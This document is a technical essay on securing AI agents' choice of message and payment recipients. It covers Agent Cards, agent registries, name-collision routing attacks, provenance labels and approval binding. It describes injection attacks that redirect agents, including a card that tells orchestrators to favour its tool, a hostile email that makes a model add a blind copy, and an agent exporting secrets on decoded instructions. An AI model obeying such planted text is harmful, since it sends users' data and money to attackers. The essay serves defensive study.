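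European figures mostly measure how much the service is used. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026), a review of that year, counts more than 2,700 participating providers. In Luxembourg, according to *Verification of Payee* by the bankers' association ABBL, 60% of checks gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, and in 7% verification wasn't possible. An agent that stopped for anything less than a match would interrupt its user in two payments out of five. Few of those can be attempted frauds. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* attributes mismatches to aliases, truncated names and the lack of a standard method for comparing names, and warns that customers who often see mismatch messages can learn to ignore them. A company that checks agents' recipients by name will have the same trouble with "Alex", "Alexander" and "A. Marsh", so it has reason to store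 an identifier after the first confirmed match and stop comparing names.

French data can't yet show whether the payee check has had an effect, because it ran for less than three months of 2025. The Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) puts fraud by manipulation, in which the victim is deceived into paying, at €516 million that year, up 34%. Transfers accounted for €376 million of it. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) includes substituted account numbers in the total. A name check addresses these directly, but the most common form of the fraud involves a caller posing as the victim's bank adviser, who can persuade the victim to ignore a warning.

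### Agent Cards and signatures

An agent that passes a task to another agent needs that agent's endpoint. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and gives its endpoint. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the format. The card is normally at a fixed path on the agent's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It has 14 fields, eight of them required, including a name, a description, a list of skills and the supported interfaces. The name, description and skills contain free text, which the orchestrator (the agent that assigns the tasks) places in its model's context.

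A2A doesn't define how the orchestrator learns which domain to ask. An operator may configure the domain, or a registry may supply it. Fetching the card over HTTPS then shows that it came from a server authorised for that domain, but not which company runs the domain or whether the card's text is accurate.

A card may also have a signature. The publisher computes it from the card's contents with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the key's holder issued this card and that nobody has altered it since. The reader must get the public key from a source other than the card, because an impostor can sign a false card with their own key.

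Signatures on agent cards are optional in A2A. An orchestrator that also accepts unsigned cards gains little from signed ones, since an impostor can leave the signature out. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, tested a different protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, where message signatures are also optional, and found integrity failures and data leaks without strict enforcement. An operator who relies on signed cards should therefore have the code refuse any card without a valid signature from the expected key.

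### One design for an agent registry

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry modelled on the domain name system. Most of the team work at the China Internet Network Information Center. The design has three layers: a Root that keeps the list of approved registries, the registries that enrol agents, and Resolvers that copy the registries' records and answer searches.

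An agent keeps its existing identifier, and the registry adds its own suffix. In their notation, with I_a as the agent's identifier and S_r as the suffix, the registered identity is

F_a = Normalize(I_a).S_r

so an agent at abc.com, enrolled under the suffix atiagent.cn, becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The longer name shows which registry vouched for it.

| Step | Who acts | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
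| Registration | The owner submits an identifier, an endpoint, a list of capabilities and a public key | Nothing yet, because these are the owner's claims |
| Verification | The registry asks the owner to place a specific record in the domain's settings | The applicant controls the domain |
| Publication | The registry issues certificates and a trust card, and adds the event to a log | Later changes leave a trace |
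| Lookup | The Resolver drops expired and revoked agents and those from unapproved registries | The record was valid when the Resolver last copied it |
| Connection | The requesting agent checks the certificates | The other side holds the registered key |

The trust card contains the fingerprint of the agent's identity certificate, a reference to the log entry, a trust level and the entry's status, such as active or revoked. A requesting agent can choose among three levels of checking. The basic level checks both sides' certificates, the next also checks the log, and the strictest also compares the certificate's key with the domain's signed records. The strictest level is close to pinning, but whoever controls the domain can change the records, so an operator who wants the destination to stay fixed should also store the key.

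The Root can withdraw an entire compromised registry and broadcast the withdrawal. Resolvers copy records periodically, so a revoked agent may still appear in search results until the next copy. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype in which registration took 58 milliseconds on average and search took 25, fast enough to repeat a lookup before every message. They did not test the prototype against attackers.

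### Two agents with the same name

A message can go to the wrong agent even when a registry has verified every agent correctly, if the software that receives the records identifies agents by names that aren't unique. Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this error in hosts, the programs that hold a set of remote agents and send tasks to them. In A2A, the name on an agent's card is meant for people to read and doesn't have to be unique, and the card has no stable identifier. Some hosts still route requests by name, so if two agents are both called "payments", the host silently picks one.

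Kumar traced the code from registration to dispatch in seven open-source implementations from six organisations, each at a fixed version, and gave two test agents the same name. In six of them, the request meant for the trusted agent went only to the other agent's connection. The seventh put both agents on the same message route.

| Implementation | What the display name became | Where the request went |
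|---|---|---|
| Google ADK for Python | Name of a local agent | First agent with that name, after a warning |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | Name of a local agent | First agent with that name |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a handoff tool | First agent with that name |
| UiPath LangChain | Name of a generated tool | Last agent registered |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a generated tool | Last agent registered |
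| AutoDev | Key in a table of connections | Last agent registered |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Message topic and queue | One route shared by both agents |

The attack works only if five conditions hold. The host must have admitted both agents, since sharing a name doesn't enrol an agent. The attacker must control the name on one agent's card, either by owning the agent or by breaking into it. That agent must also win the name collision, either by coming first or last, whichever the software favours, or by being able to read the shared route. Someone or something must choose the recipient by name, so a program that always sends to a fixed endpoint is safe from this attack. Finally, the trusted agent must be entitled to data or powers that the other is not. Kumar's attacker is therefore a partner, a marketplace seller or a compromised supplier, not a stranger on the internet.

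When the conditions hold, the wrong agent receives the request, which may include documents and parts of the conversation, and can send back a false answer. In the connections Kumar tested, the wrong agent received none of the trusted agent's credentials, because the host usually selected the wrong agent's whole configuration instead of mixing the two. Solace is a partial exception because it sends the caller's configuration with the request. If the operator has put access tokens in that configuration and the wrong agent can read the route, it gets the tokens. The wrong agent didn't gain the trusted agent's tools, and no collision triggered a privileged action by itself. With UiPath and BeeAI, however, the wrong agent's answer reached a model that had access to a private tool. A scripted model then used the tool, which shows that this can happen but not how often a real model would do it.

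In the tests of Google's two kits, Kumar set the duplicate names by hand. Other code in the kits copies names from cards, but Kumar did not show that an attacker could get the necessary record into a real Google Cloud project. The Solace test stopped when the software published the message. The queue's settings determine whether the other agent would intercept it, stand by, or only block delivery. Kumar chose the seven implementations because they had the fault, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Still, at least six paths in A2A's own sample code filed connections by card name, and a search for the exact line found it in 83 public repositories, many of them copies and tutorials.

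Seven other implementations had controls that prevented a silent substitution. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET and Agent Framework for Python reject duplicate names, as do Google's kits for Java and Go. Google's Python and TypeScript kits are among those affected. The Strands kit for TypeScript also rejects names that become identical after the software standardises their spelling. The python-a2a library adds a suffix to the later name, and Agno routes requests by an identifier that the operator controls. Kumar ranks suffixes below a stable, authenticated identifier because an alias that depends on arrival order can change.

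The remedy is to keep the identity under which the host admitted the agent:

```
unsafe:  routes[card.name]   = connection
safe:    routes[enrolled_id] = connection
```

The operator or registry assigns `enrolled_id` and binds it to the configured endpoint or expected signing key, because an agent that declared its own identifier could copy another agent's. The card's name can still appear on screen. If an older interface accepts only names, the host should refuse duplicates, including names that become identical after the host cleans them up. A warning isn't enough, since Google's Python kit warned and then sent the request to the wrong agent. The host should attach credentials only after it has settled the identity, and should reject a refreshed card that unexpectedly changes it. A developer can test this by registering two agents with the same name, in both orders, and confirming that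 the host either refuses or reaches the intended endpoint each time.

### A registry entry as hostile input

An entry can have the right name and endpoint and still contain text written to influence the model that reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for such text in public Agent Cards. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled the cards independently, judging 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a tool for analysing cryptocurrencies, and its description included an instruction to recommend that tool above others. A person would take this for advertising, but an orchestrator's model may follow it and send the task to that agent.

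Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort possible manipulations into ten kinds. Some bias the choice of agent, some misstate what an agent can do, and others evade checks. One kind changes the advertised endpoint to send the orchestrator to an unintended destination. If the operator has already enrolled the agent, ordinary code can catch the change by comparing the new endpoint with the stored one.

To detect the rest, they built SecCard, which checks the card's format, applies fixed rules and has a separate language model without tools judge the text. On the 310 public cards, GPT-5.5 was the judge that agreed best with the human labels. It caught 25 of the 28 cards that people had marked suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 129 benign cards, nearly half, which would be too many for it to be useful for admitting agents automatically.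 When the researchers inserted manipulations into 60 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered versions and flagged one of the 60 originals. On 260 cards written entirely by a language model, detection ranged from 25.8% with Mistral Nemo to 92.3% with GPT-5.5.

These figures measure how often a judge spots the text, which doesn't establish whether the text would have redirected a working orchestrator. Still, because the judge missed three of 28 cards, operators should use such a judge to help review new agents but not as the only safeguard. If the operator then pins the agent's identifier and endpoint and assigns it to particular tasks, its description no longer affects where those tasks go. The description can still influence the model in other ways, as the poisoned tool descriptions in the Invariant Labs test did, so the host should withhold any free text that the model doesn't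 need.

### A verified identity and the intended recipient

Suppose the writer of the change-of-address notice owns billing.example, sets up an agent there called "Marsh Purchasing" and applies to a registry of the kind Zhang and colleagues propose. The registry issues an identity because the applicant controls the domain. The agent's card has a valid signature, the log is accurate and the connection is encrypted. If the accounts assistant sends the June statement there, it goes to a stranger even though every check passed, because none of the checks established that billing.example has any connection with Marsh's employer. A domain check also passes for someone who has just bought a customer's lapsed domain.

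Verifying an agent's identity also gives little assurance about how it will behave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a properly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe output, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that an agent with a harmless card may behave differently once it has the task. An attacker who breaks into a legitimate company's server can replace its card and inherit the trust others had placed in the domain. The log would show a change in registration, but not whether someone else had taken control of the same key.

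A registry also cannot show which of two genuine people the user meant. If Ruth asks the assistant to pay Alex and the model chooses Brandt, the bank will still return a match, because Brandt's name matches Brandt's account.

A record of how and when somebody verified each entry would also let the operator set different requirements for different messages. The assistant might send a meeting time to an agent whose registry has checked only its domain. The operator could require that a member of staff has confirmed the address with the customer by phone before the assistant sends a list of what the customer owes.

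## Addresses discovered during the task

Some recipients are not on any list or registry because nobody at the company has heard of them yet. For example, a new supplier sends its first invoice, and Ruth types "reply to whoever sent the invoice." After a meeting, she types "write to the address in the notes." An allowlist would block both messages, even though Ruth asked for them. To let them through without allowing every address, code can check where each address came from and whether that kind of source may supply a recipient for this task.

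"Whoever sent the invoice" refers to a sender field, which code can read from the message without the model. But if the model has to search for the invoice first, anyone who sends an email headed "Invoice" could become the recipient. It is safer if Ruth has the message open, because the application then knows which one she means. "The address in the notes" is free text, and how far it can be trusted depends on who can edit the notes. If only Ruth can, the address is as trustworthy as one she typed. A shared page may hold an address that anyone in the meeting added, and a note that the assistant saved last week may hold one from a stranger's email.

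### Labelling an address and carrying the label

Provenance checking starts when a piece of text enters the agent's context. The surrounding software records its source and how far to trust it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), which presents a checking system called PACT, gives every value v a tag with three parts:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ(v) is its trust level, and B(v) is the set of obligations, or checks, still open. The user's instructions get the level "user", and each tool's output gets the level set in the tool's declaration.

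One label per tool result is often too coarse. An email's sender field and its body should have different labels, as should the address in a contact record and a comment box that customers can fill in. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which describes another checker of this kind, warns that tracking individual fields achieves nothing if the developer lets every field inherit the label of the whole result.

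The software then carries the labels through everything the agent derives. When two values combine, PACT merges their tags:

merge = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When the model combines values, the new value keeps all their sources and open checks, and takes the lowest of their trust levels. If the model joins "alex.marsh" from the contacts to "billing.example" from a change-of-address notice, the resulting address is no more trustworthy than the notice. Copying, summarising or saving a value never raises its trust level.

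When the agent tries to send a message, the enforcement point looks up the label of every recipient, including those in "cc" and "bcc", and checks whether the field permits that label. An address with no identifiable source should fail this check.

Carrying the label through a language model is hard because the model takes in text and produces text without labels. Software can recover the label by searching the earlier material for whatever the model wrote. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a system called IntentFlow that does this. It first replaces lookalike characters and removes invisible ones, then searches for each value, with a similarity match as a fallback. It traces each recipient in a list separately and gives the list the label of its least trusted member. An earlier version compared the whole list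 as one string, which let through an attacker's address added to a legitimate one.

Alternatively, the software can hide the address from the model. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, describe SA-CUA, an agent that works through the screen with mouse and keyboard. One model reads untrusted parts of the screen and has no tools. A second model plans and acts, but receives the first model's findings only as redacted variables. Each variable keeps its label without any searching, but the planning model can't see the address it stands for.

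### The labels on Marsh's new address

Suppose Ruth asks the accounts assistant to send Alex the June statement, and the rule accepts addresses from Ruth's request or the company's contacts. The assistant might write any of the following in the "to" field.

| Address in the call | Source the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `alex.marsh@example.org` | Company contacts | Pass |
| `alex.marsh@billing.example` | Body of yesterday's email | Hold |
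| `alex.marsh@billing.example`, from a contact the assistant saved this morning | The same email, by way of the contacts | Hold |
| `alex.marsh@example.com` | None, because the model made it up | Refuse |
| `alex.brandt@example.net` | Company contacts | Pass |

The agent will handle the saved contact correctly only if the contacts database stores the label with the address. If it stores only the address, a later lookup will return it as a trusted contact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, therefore recommends that the record of a tool call include the tool, its arguments, its result and the later steps that used that result.

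The hold only flags the new address for someone to confirm, since a genuine notice would have the same label. If Ruth types the new address into her request, it counts as hers and passes, even though the email also contains it. IntentFlow follows that rule but accepts any fragment of the request, so a user who types manager@company.com also authorises ager@company.com. Code should instead extract whole addresses from the request and compare the recipient with those.

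### Trusted addresses that nobody asked for

Brandt's address passes because it comes from the company's own contacts. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In their example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. They wrote 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material, and a check based only on where the value came from let all 50 through.

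IntentFlow stopped all 50 attacks by adding a second condition. Before the agent acts, software turns the user's request into a short structured list of what the request authorises, and the recipient must match that list or appear in the request itself. IntentFlow allowed all 50 legitimate tasks in the same set. A stricter check, which accepted only values written word for word in the request, also stopped every attack, but it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks because they named a person or a server by an alias. IntentFlow looks up aliases in a small, hand-maintained directory.

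The benchmark supplied the correct list of authorised values for each task, so these results measure how well the comparison works, not how well software reads requests. Ruth's sentence gives only the name "Alex", which matches two contacts. IntentFlow's strict version blocks a call when it can't resolve an alias. Another version asks the user, which is better here.

### ActGov: permitted sources for each argument

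A company can write its provenance rule once by listing the acceptable sources for each kind of argument. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts sources into six classes: a target the user named, a trusted document belonging to the task, a value derived from the task's context, untrusted injected content, a value the model generated, and unknown. It also sorts targets by role, such as a payee, a calendar participant or the recipient of an outgoing message, and sets the permitted classes for each role. The same address may therefore be acceptable as a calendar participant but not as a payee.

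"Model-generated" is a useful class because an invented address comes from no document, so a filter that looks only for hostile text would miss it. ActGov's rules for one benchmark generally require approval for a model-generated value, and its rules for another don't let the agent make a travel reservation with a provider that the model generated. A target that came from a tool result can pass if earlier permitted steps in the same task read the relevant resource, which would suit a request like "reply to whoever sent the invoice."

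A language model drafts the rules, a solver called Z3 checks them against a set of safety conditions, and an administrator reviews them. While the agent runs, ordinary code applies the finished rules. The weak point is the classification, because a language model decides which of the six classes a value belongs to. The solver can prove that the rules never let injected content choose a payee, but that doesn't help if the model classifies injected content as "derived from the task's context". The model could easily make that mistake with the Marsh notice, which contains no instructions and concerns a customer the task may well involve.

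In tests with four models on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to take its targets from outside content, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs with the defence, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without it. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, no attacks succeeded with the defence. When there was no attack, the defence reduced task completion by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, the reduction ranged from zero with Qwen3.6-flash to nearly 17 points with DeepSeek-v4-pro.

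Those figures come from rules developed and tested on the same benchmark. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules made for AgentDyn. An operator who copies another company's provenance rules will probably get a safe agent that completes few ordinary tasks.

### Data Flow Control: a rule derived from the task

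Software can also write new rules for each request instead of relying on one standing rule. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) uses a technique called Data Flow Control, which treats an agent's run as a database. Each tool has one table for its inputs and another for its outputs, and a proposed call is a row to be inserted. Code checks the row against the rules before inserting it. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions, guided by a few hand-corrected examples.

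For a payment or an email, the rule takes one of three forms. If the request names the recipient, the address in the call must match it. If the request calls for no such message or payment, the rule compares the recipient with a dummy value that matches no real address, so every call fails. If the request tells the agent to find the recipient somewhere, the address must appear in what the agent read there, and a language model also judges whether somebody planted it. In one example, the agent can transfer money only to an account number that appears in a bill it fetched from a website.

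How much does that leave to whoever wrote the bill? Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to pay the bill on a supplier's web page.

| Where the account number comes from | Does it appear on the page? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An email from a stranger | No | Refused |
| The supplier's genuine bill | Yes | Paid |
| A visitor's comment under the bill, telling agents to use this account instead | Yes | The judge should refuse it |
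| A forged bill with the forger's own account in the usual place | Yes | Paid |

The rule blocks everyone who can't write to that page, which is most people. The judge is the only defence against those who can, and it checks for signs of a planted instruction, which a competent forgery doesn't contain. If Ruth had asked the assistant to write to Marsh "at the address in the latest email", a rule of this form would accept the address in the notice for the same reason.

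The test also accepts any string that occurs in the text, so a page containing alex.marsh@example.org would authorise marsh@example.org, which may belong to someone else. Under the instructions for writing rules, the model guards only the main recipient, because the engine can't handle lists such as "cc" and "bcc". No rule would therefore check a blind copy to a stranger, and an operator who adopts the idea needs separate code for those fields.

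On AgentDyn with the model Qwen3 235B, the system completed 61% of tasks with no successful attacks, the best combination among the ten defences that Summers and colleagues compared. Much of that result depended on how the software handled refusals. When it ended the run at the first violation, task completion was 36.2 points lower than the undefended agent's. When it gave a generic warning and let the agent try again, completion was 10.5 points lower. When it explained the broken rule and named the proper source, completion was 6.5 points higher. Explaining the rule is a sensible way to refuse a recipient if the rule is tight, because the message also directs a misled agent towards whatever the rule accepts.

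### Agent-Sentry: past behaviour, known values and a judge

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits from records of the agent's earlier runs, including where each argument came from, and checks a new call in up to three stages.

The first stage checks the pattern of the call without reading any of the text. For example, a call is unusual if a sensitive value came from an untrusted source that doesn't contain it. This stage has two versions, a trained classifier and a set of rules built from 11 hand-written detectors, and either can allow the call, block it or pass it on. The next stage looks the value up in a list of those the agent used in earlier legitimate runs, and allows the call if the value is known and comes from a trusted source this time. Any remaining calls go to a language model, which is given the user's request, the proposed call and short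 excerpts of the material behind it, and decides whether the user asked for the call.

An example from the Agent-Sentry tests shows its advantage over an ordinary allowlist. In some tasks the user wants to email a woman named Lily. In others the user has asked only to delete a calendar event, but a hostile text tells the agent to email her. An allowlist that includes Lily's address permits both emails, and one that omits it blocks both. Agent-Sentry detects that in the second case the address came from a tool result and not from the user, and the judge finds no request to email anyone.

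In the main result, the system with rules blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of benign runs, on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Sequeira and colleagues fitted the rules and the list of known values to the same runs they tested them on, to match the full coverage that competing systems get from hand-written policies. When they held back a fifth of the runs at a time for testing, the system blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of benign runs. These figures are closer to what a new deployment would see, with the system interrupting about one legitimate run in eight instead of one in twenty.

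Such a system struggles with discovered addresses. On the researchers' larger benchmark, the classifier version did worst on the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often uses values from issue text and product results. The judge handles those cases by distinguishing a value in ordinary descriptive text from one in a passage that contains orders or claims of authority. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks like a real one. The forged bill gets past both this system and Data Flow Control because nothing in the document marks it as forged, and only outside evidence can show that it is.

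### Labels from the model and labels from the software

Agent-Sentry also acknowledges a second weakness, which is that it relies on the model driving the agent to report where each value came from. Extra instructions tell the model to name a source for every argument, and the software removes those notes before the tool runs. If the notice has misled the model about Marsh's address, the model may also report that the address came from Ruth. Agent-Sentry reduces the risk by searching the claimed source for the value and checking whether the value also occurs in untrusted text, but it still starts from the model's account. ActGov does better by using a model that only fills in such records, though that model also has to interpret text an attacker may have written.

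*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tests the alternative, in which the software layer between the agent and its tools creates and keeps the labels. The paper calls this decode-time provenance binding, because the layer attaches an "untrusted" label when a tool decodes hidden or encoded content, such as text extracted from a picture in an email signature. The layer signs each label with a secret key that it never shares, and records the label in a ledger that agents can't edit. Agents receive only a reference to the result.

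In the most telling experiment, a compromised agent held a valid "trusted" label from reading a harmless configuration file. It then tried to export secrets on an instruction decoded from an image, and presented that label. A checker that relied on the presented label allowed the export. The layer blocked it because its own ledger recorded that untrusted content had entered the agent's context.

Removing parts of the system one at a time showed that the signatures and the ledger prevent different failures. The genuine but irrelevant label got through when the ledger was removed, because its signature was valid. With the signatures removed, the ledger still protected calls within one system, but a checker on another system accepted a forged label because it had nothing else to check. An accounts assistant that passes a recipient to another company's agent would need both.

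The tests covered 24 hidden instructions, one logo and one very small model. All 24 attacks succeeded with no defence, and none succeeded with the full system. A simple tracker without signatures or a ledger also stopped all 24, as long as no agent tampered with the labels. The protection depends on a complete register of decoding tools. When the researchers left one tool out, the system classed its output as trusted and the attack succeeded.

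Blocking every important call once untrusted text has entered the context would be too restrictive for a mail agent. Yocam and colleagues apply this rule only to decoded content. If an operator extended it to all email bodies, the assistant couldn't send a statement even to Marsh's old address after opening the mailbox. For recipients, it is more practical for the software to keep the label on each address and check that label.

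### Promoting an address to trusted

If a value's trust label can only be lowered, the system will eventually block legitimate work. Yocam and colleagues ran three legitimate tasks, and their system blocked one, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. They then added promotion, a logged step in which a person or a policy relabels one specific value as trusted, and all three tasks succeeded. An attack using content from the same tool still failed, because the attacker had no way to trigger a promotion. Only one task's outcome changed, so the result shows that promotion can work alongside the block but is weak evidence of how much work it would save in an office.

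Attackers could exploit promotion to get their own addresses approved. *Causality Laundering* puts the step outside the language model and suggests tying each permission to a specific value. Seip and colleagues also require a component that never sees the candidate value to work out from trusted sources what the value should be. Code then tests for an exact match. Under this rule, an attacker can make a promotion fail but can't get an address of their choosing accepted. Asking a second model "is this really Marsh's address?" breaks the rule, because the text being checked can influence the model's answer.

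Checking only the form of a value isn't enough either, because every address in the accounts example is a valid email address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of trust labels in agents, regards promotion as low-risk in some settings when the value comes from a small fixed set, such as category tags for a reply. With n options, an attacker can influence at most log₂ n bits. That may be harmless for tags, but a choice between two contacts is only one bit, and controlling it is enough to send Marsh's debts to Brandt.

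Checking an address against a directory adds almost no overhead per message. SA-CUA does this for people, using a contact book that the user sets up beforehand. The check works well against impersonators. In a trial of ten difficult tasks, Claude Sonnet 5, running without SA-CUA, twice sent a sales report to a lookalike of the colleague it was meant for. An exact comparison with the contact book would have caught both messages. Claude Opus 5 made no such mistake.

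But a directory can't be used to verify an address it doesn't contain. SA-CUA stopped every attack in its tests, yet with the model Qwen3.8-27B it completed 30.6% and 50.5% of two sets of ordinary tasks, compared with 58.3% and 90.9% for the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks depended on information that no trusted source could confirm. Marsh's new address has the same problem. The directory returns the old one, so the match fails and the statement is held. If a clerk has meanwhile copied the new address from the notice into the directory, the match succeeds but doesn't show that the address is genuine.

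A call to a known number can confirm a new address, as it can a registry entry, if the number was on file before the notice arrived. The call takes a few minutes, and perhaps a day longer if Marsh is away. That is reasonable for a change of address, which a customer makes once in several years, and for a new supplier's first invoice, if the company can find a number independently. It would be unreasonable for every message. The call also fails if the number on file is wrong or an attacker controls it.

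Asking the user to confirm an address is quicker, and it can let the agent finish a lot of work that would otherwise be blocked. In one test by Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, IntentFlow allowed 14 of 30 legitimate requests involving server addresses (46.7%) when it blocked whatever it couldn't resolve, and 28 (93.3%) when it asked the user instead. No attack succeeded in either case, but the test assumed that the user always answers correctly. Seip and colleagues designed SA-CUA to avoid repeated questions because people who see many of them start approving without looking.

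Even an attentive user can confirm only what they know. Ruth can settle which Alex she means, but she doesn't know who controls billing.example. If the assistant asks "send to Alex Marsh's new address?", her yes adds no evidence beyond the notice itself. The question should show the new address, where it came from and the address already on file. Ruth has been on the phone with Marsh all morning, so once she sees those details she can ask Marsh whether the new address is right. How the application displays her answer and ensures that the message follows it is a separate problem.

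A promotion should cover as little as possible, whatever its basis. In PACT, only an explicit certificate can raise a value's trust, and only for a particular role. Ruth's confirmation that Marsh reads mail at the new address would let the assistant send the statement there, but not accept new bank details from that address. The log should keep the original label beside the promotion, with the name of whoever approved it and the evidence they used. Changing the address in the company's contacts remains a separate decision, as it does for an allowlist.

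## Keeping the recipient unchanged between approval and dispatch

Suppose Ruth has phoned Marsh, confirmed the address and told the accounts assistant to send the statement. Her approval protects the statement only if the message sent is the one she approved. After she approves it, the model may write a new tool call, another program may edit the saved call, or the connector to the mail service may add a recipient.

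### Checking an address and then using it

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a fact, then acts on it after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies the problem in agents, where the change can happen between one tool call and the next. The accounts assistant might look up Marsh's address, take a second or two to compose the email, and send it to an address that a clerk has replaced in the meantime.

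Lilienthal and Hong examined by hand the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that needed at least two tool calls, and found a possible gap in 56. Nobody attacked the agent, so this counts only opportunities. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Joining two calls into a single tool, so that the model no longer generated text between them, cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to under 0.1. With all three remedies in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five.

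A shorter gap gives an attacker less time, but combining tools can't remove the wait for a person to answer. Ruth may answer after ten minutes or after lunch, and the agent may read more mail while it waits. The code should therefore allow for anything to change in the meantime, and make her answer valid for only one exact message.

### One approval for one exact call

```
when the model proposes a call:
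  call = canonical form of the tool name and every argument
  refuse if the call has a field that the tool doesn't define
  store the call where the agent can't write
  digest = SHA-256(call)
  show the user a summary built from the stored call

when the user approves:
  record approval_id, digest, task and expiry time

when the agent asks to send:
  refuse if the approval is missing, expired or already used
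  refuse if the stored call, or any call the agent resubmits,
    no longer gives the approved digest
  mark the approval as used, in the same step as these checks
  send the stored call
```

The canonical form covers the whole call, including an empty "bcc" field, the subject, the text and the attachment. Someone could replace the attached file and keep its name, so the code should include a digest of the file's contents. A digest is a short fingerprint of data, and SHA-256 is a standard way to compute one. Changing a single character of the call gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two calls with the same digest.

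Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, write the computation as

Δ = Canon(q),  h = H(JCS(Δ))

Here q is the tool call with its context, such as the user and session, and Δ is its canonical form. JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and H is SHA-256. Δ never includes the agent's own explanation of the call. Small differences in how the data is written change the digest. The three tested an approval toolkit from Microsoft and found that it wrote decimal numbers in Python's style, so a checker in another language would have computed a different digest for three of five sample numbers. Such an error is annoying but safe, because it blocks a valid approval.

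Even if the code always sends the stored call, the digest reveals edits to the store and lets the code compare a resubmitted call with the approved one. But someone who can edit the store may be able to edit the recorded digest too. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, ASU, a passkey on the user's phone therefore signs a value that includes the digest and the approval's identifier. An intruder on the agent's machine can't produce that signature.

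The code has to mark the approval as used in the same step as the check, because two copies of the agent could otherwise both find it unused and both send. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, issues a one-use permit for a particular recipient and text, and the permit is used up even if the sending tool fails. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the mail server accepted the message. Because the permit is used up, Ruth may have to approve the statement again, but Marsh won't receive it twice without Ruth's knowledge.

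### An added blind copy

Suppose a hostile email has led the model to add a blind copy to the statement. The model describes its action to Ruth as "Sending Alex Marsh the June statement", which is true as far as it goes. A summary built from the stored call shows more:

```
Send email to:   alex.marsh@example.org    customer contact: Alex Marsh
Blind copy to:   copies@billing.example    NOT IN CONTACTS
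Subject:         June statement
Attachment:      Statement for June, customer: Marsh
```

Whether the design stops the blind copy depends on when it appears.

| When the blind copy appears | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before Ruth sees the summary | The summary lists it, and she can refuse |
| After she approves, in a call the agent resubmits | The digest differs, and the code refuses |
| After she approves, through an edit to the stored call | The stored call no longer gives the approved digest, and the code refuses |
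| After the code has handed the call to a connector | The code has finished its checks, and the copy goes out |

The first row depends on Ruth's attention and the last on a check further along.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

Banks in the European Union already have to do something similar. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires dynamic linking, which ties the code that authorises a remote payment to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. Any change to either makes the code invalid. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and payee, protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, and accept each code only once and only for that amount and payee.

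The rule doesn't say how to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority has said that, for devices that accept only digits, the code may include a meaningful part of the account number or none of it, as long as the other requirements are met. A bank could therefore keep the link between code and payee in its own records, much as an approval identifier points to a stored call. For email, the stored call should contain the complete address, because an approval tied only to example.org would let the agent replace Marsh with anyone else at the same company.

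One code may also authorise a batch of payments, if it is specific to the batch's total and to the payees. Read literally, this rule would not catch a swap of amounts between two payees, because the total and the list of payees stay the same. An agent that sends forty customers their statements after one approval has the same weakness if the digest covers only the addresses. The digest should cover each address together with its attachment.

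A third provision is a good model for allowlists. A payer must complete full authentication to create or change a list of trusted payees, but the bank may then skip it for payments to anyone on the list. The payer checks carefully when the list changes and sees fewer prompts afterwards.

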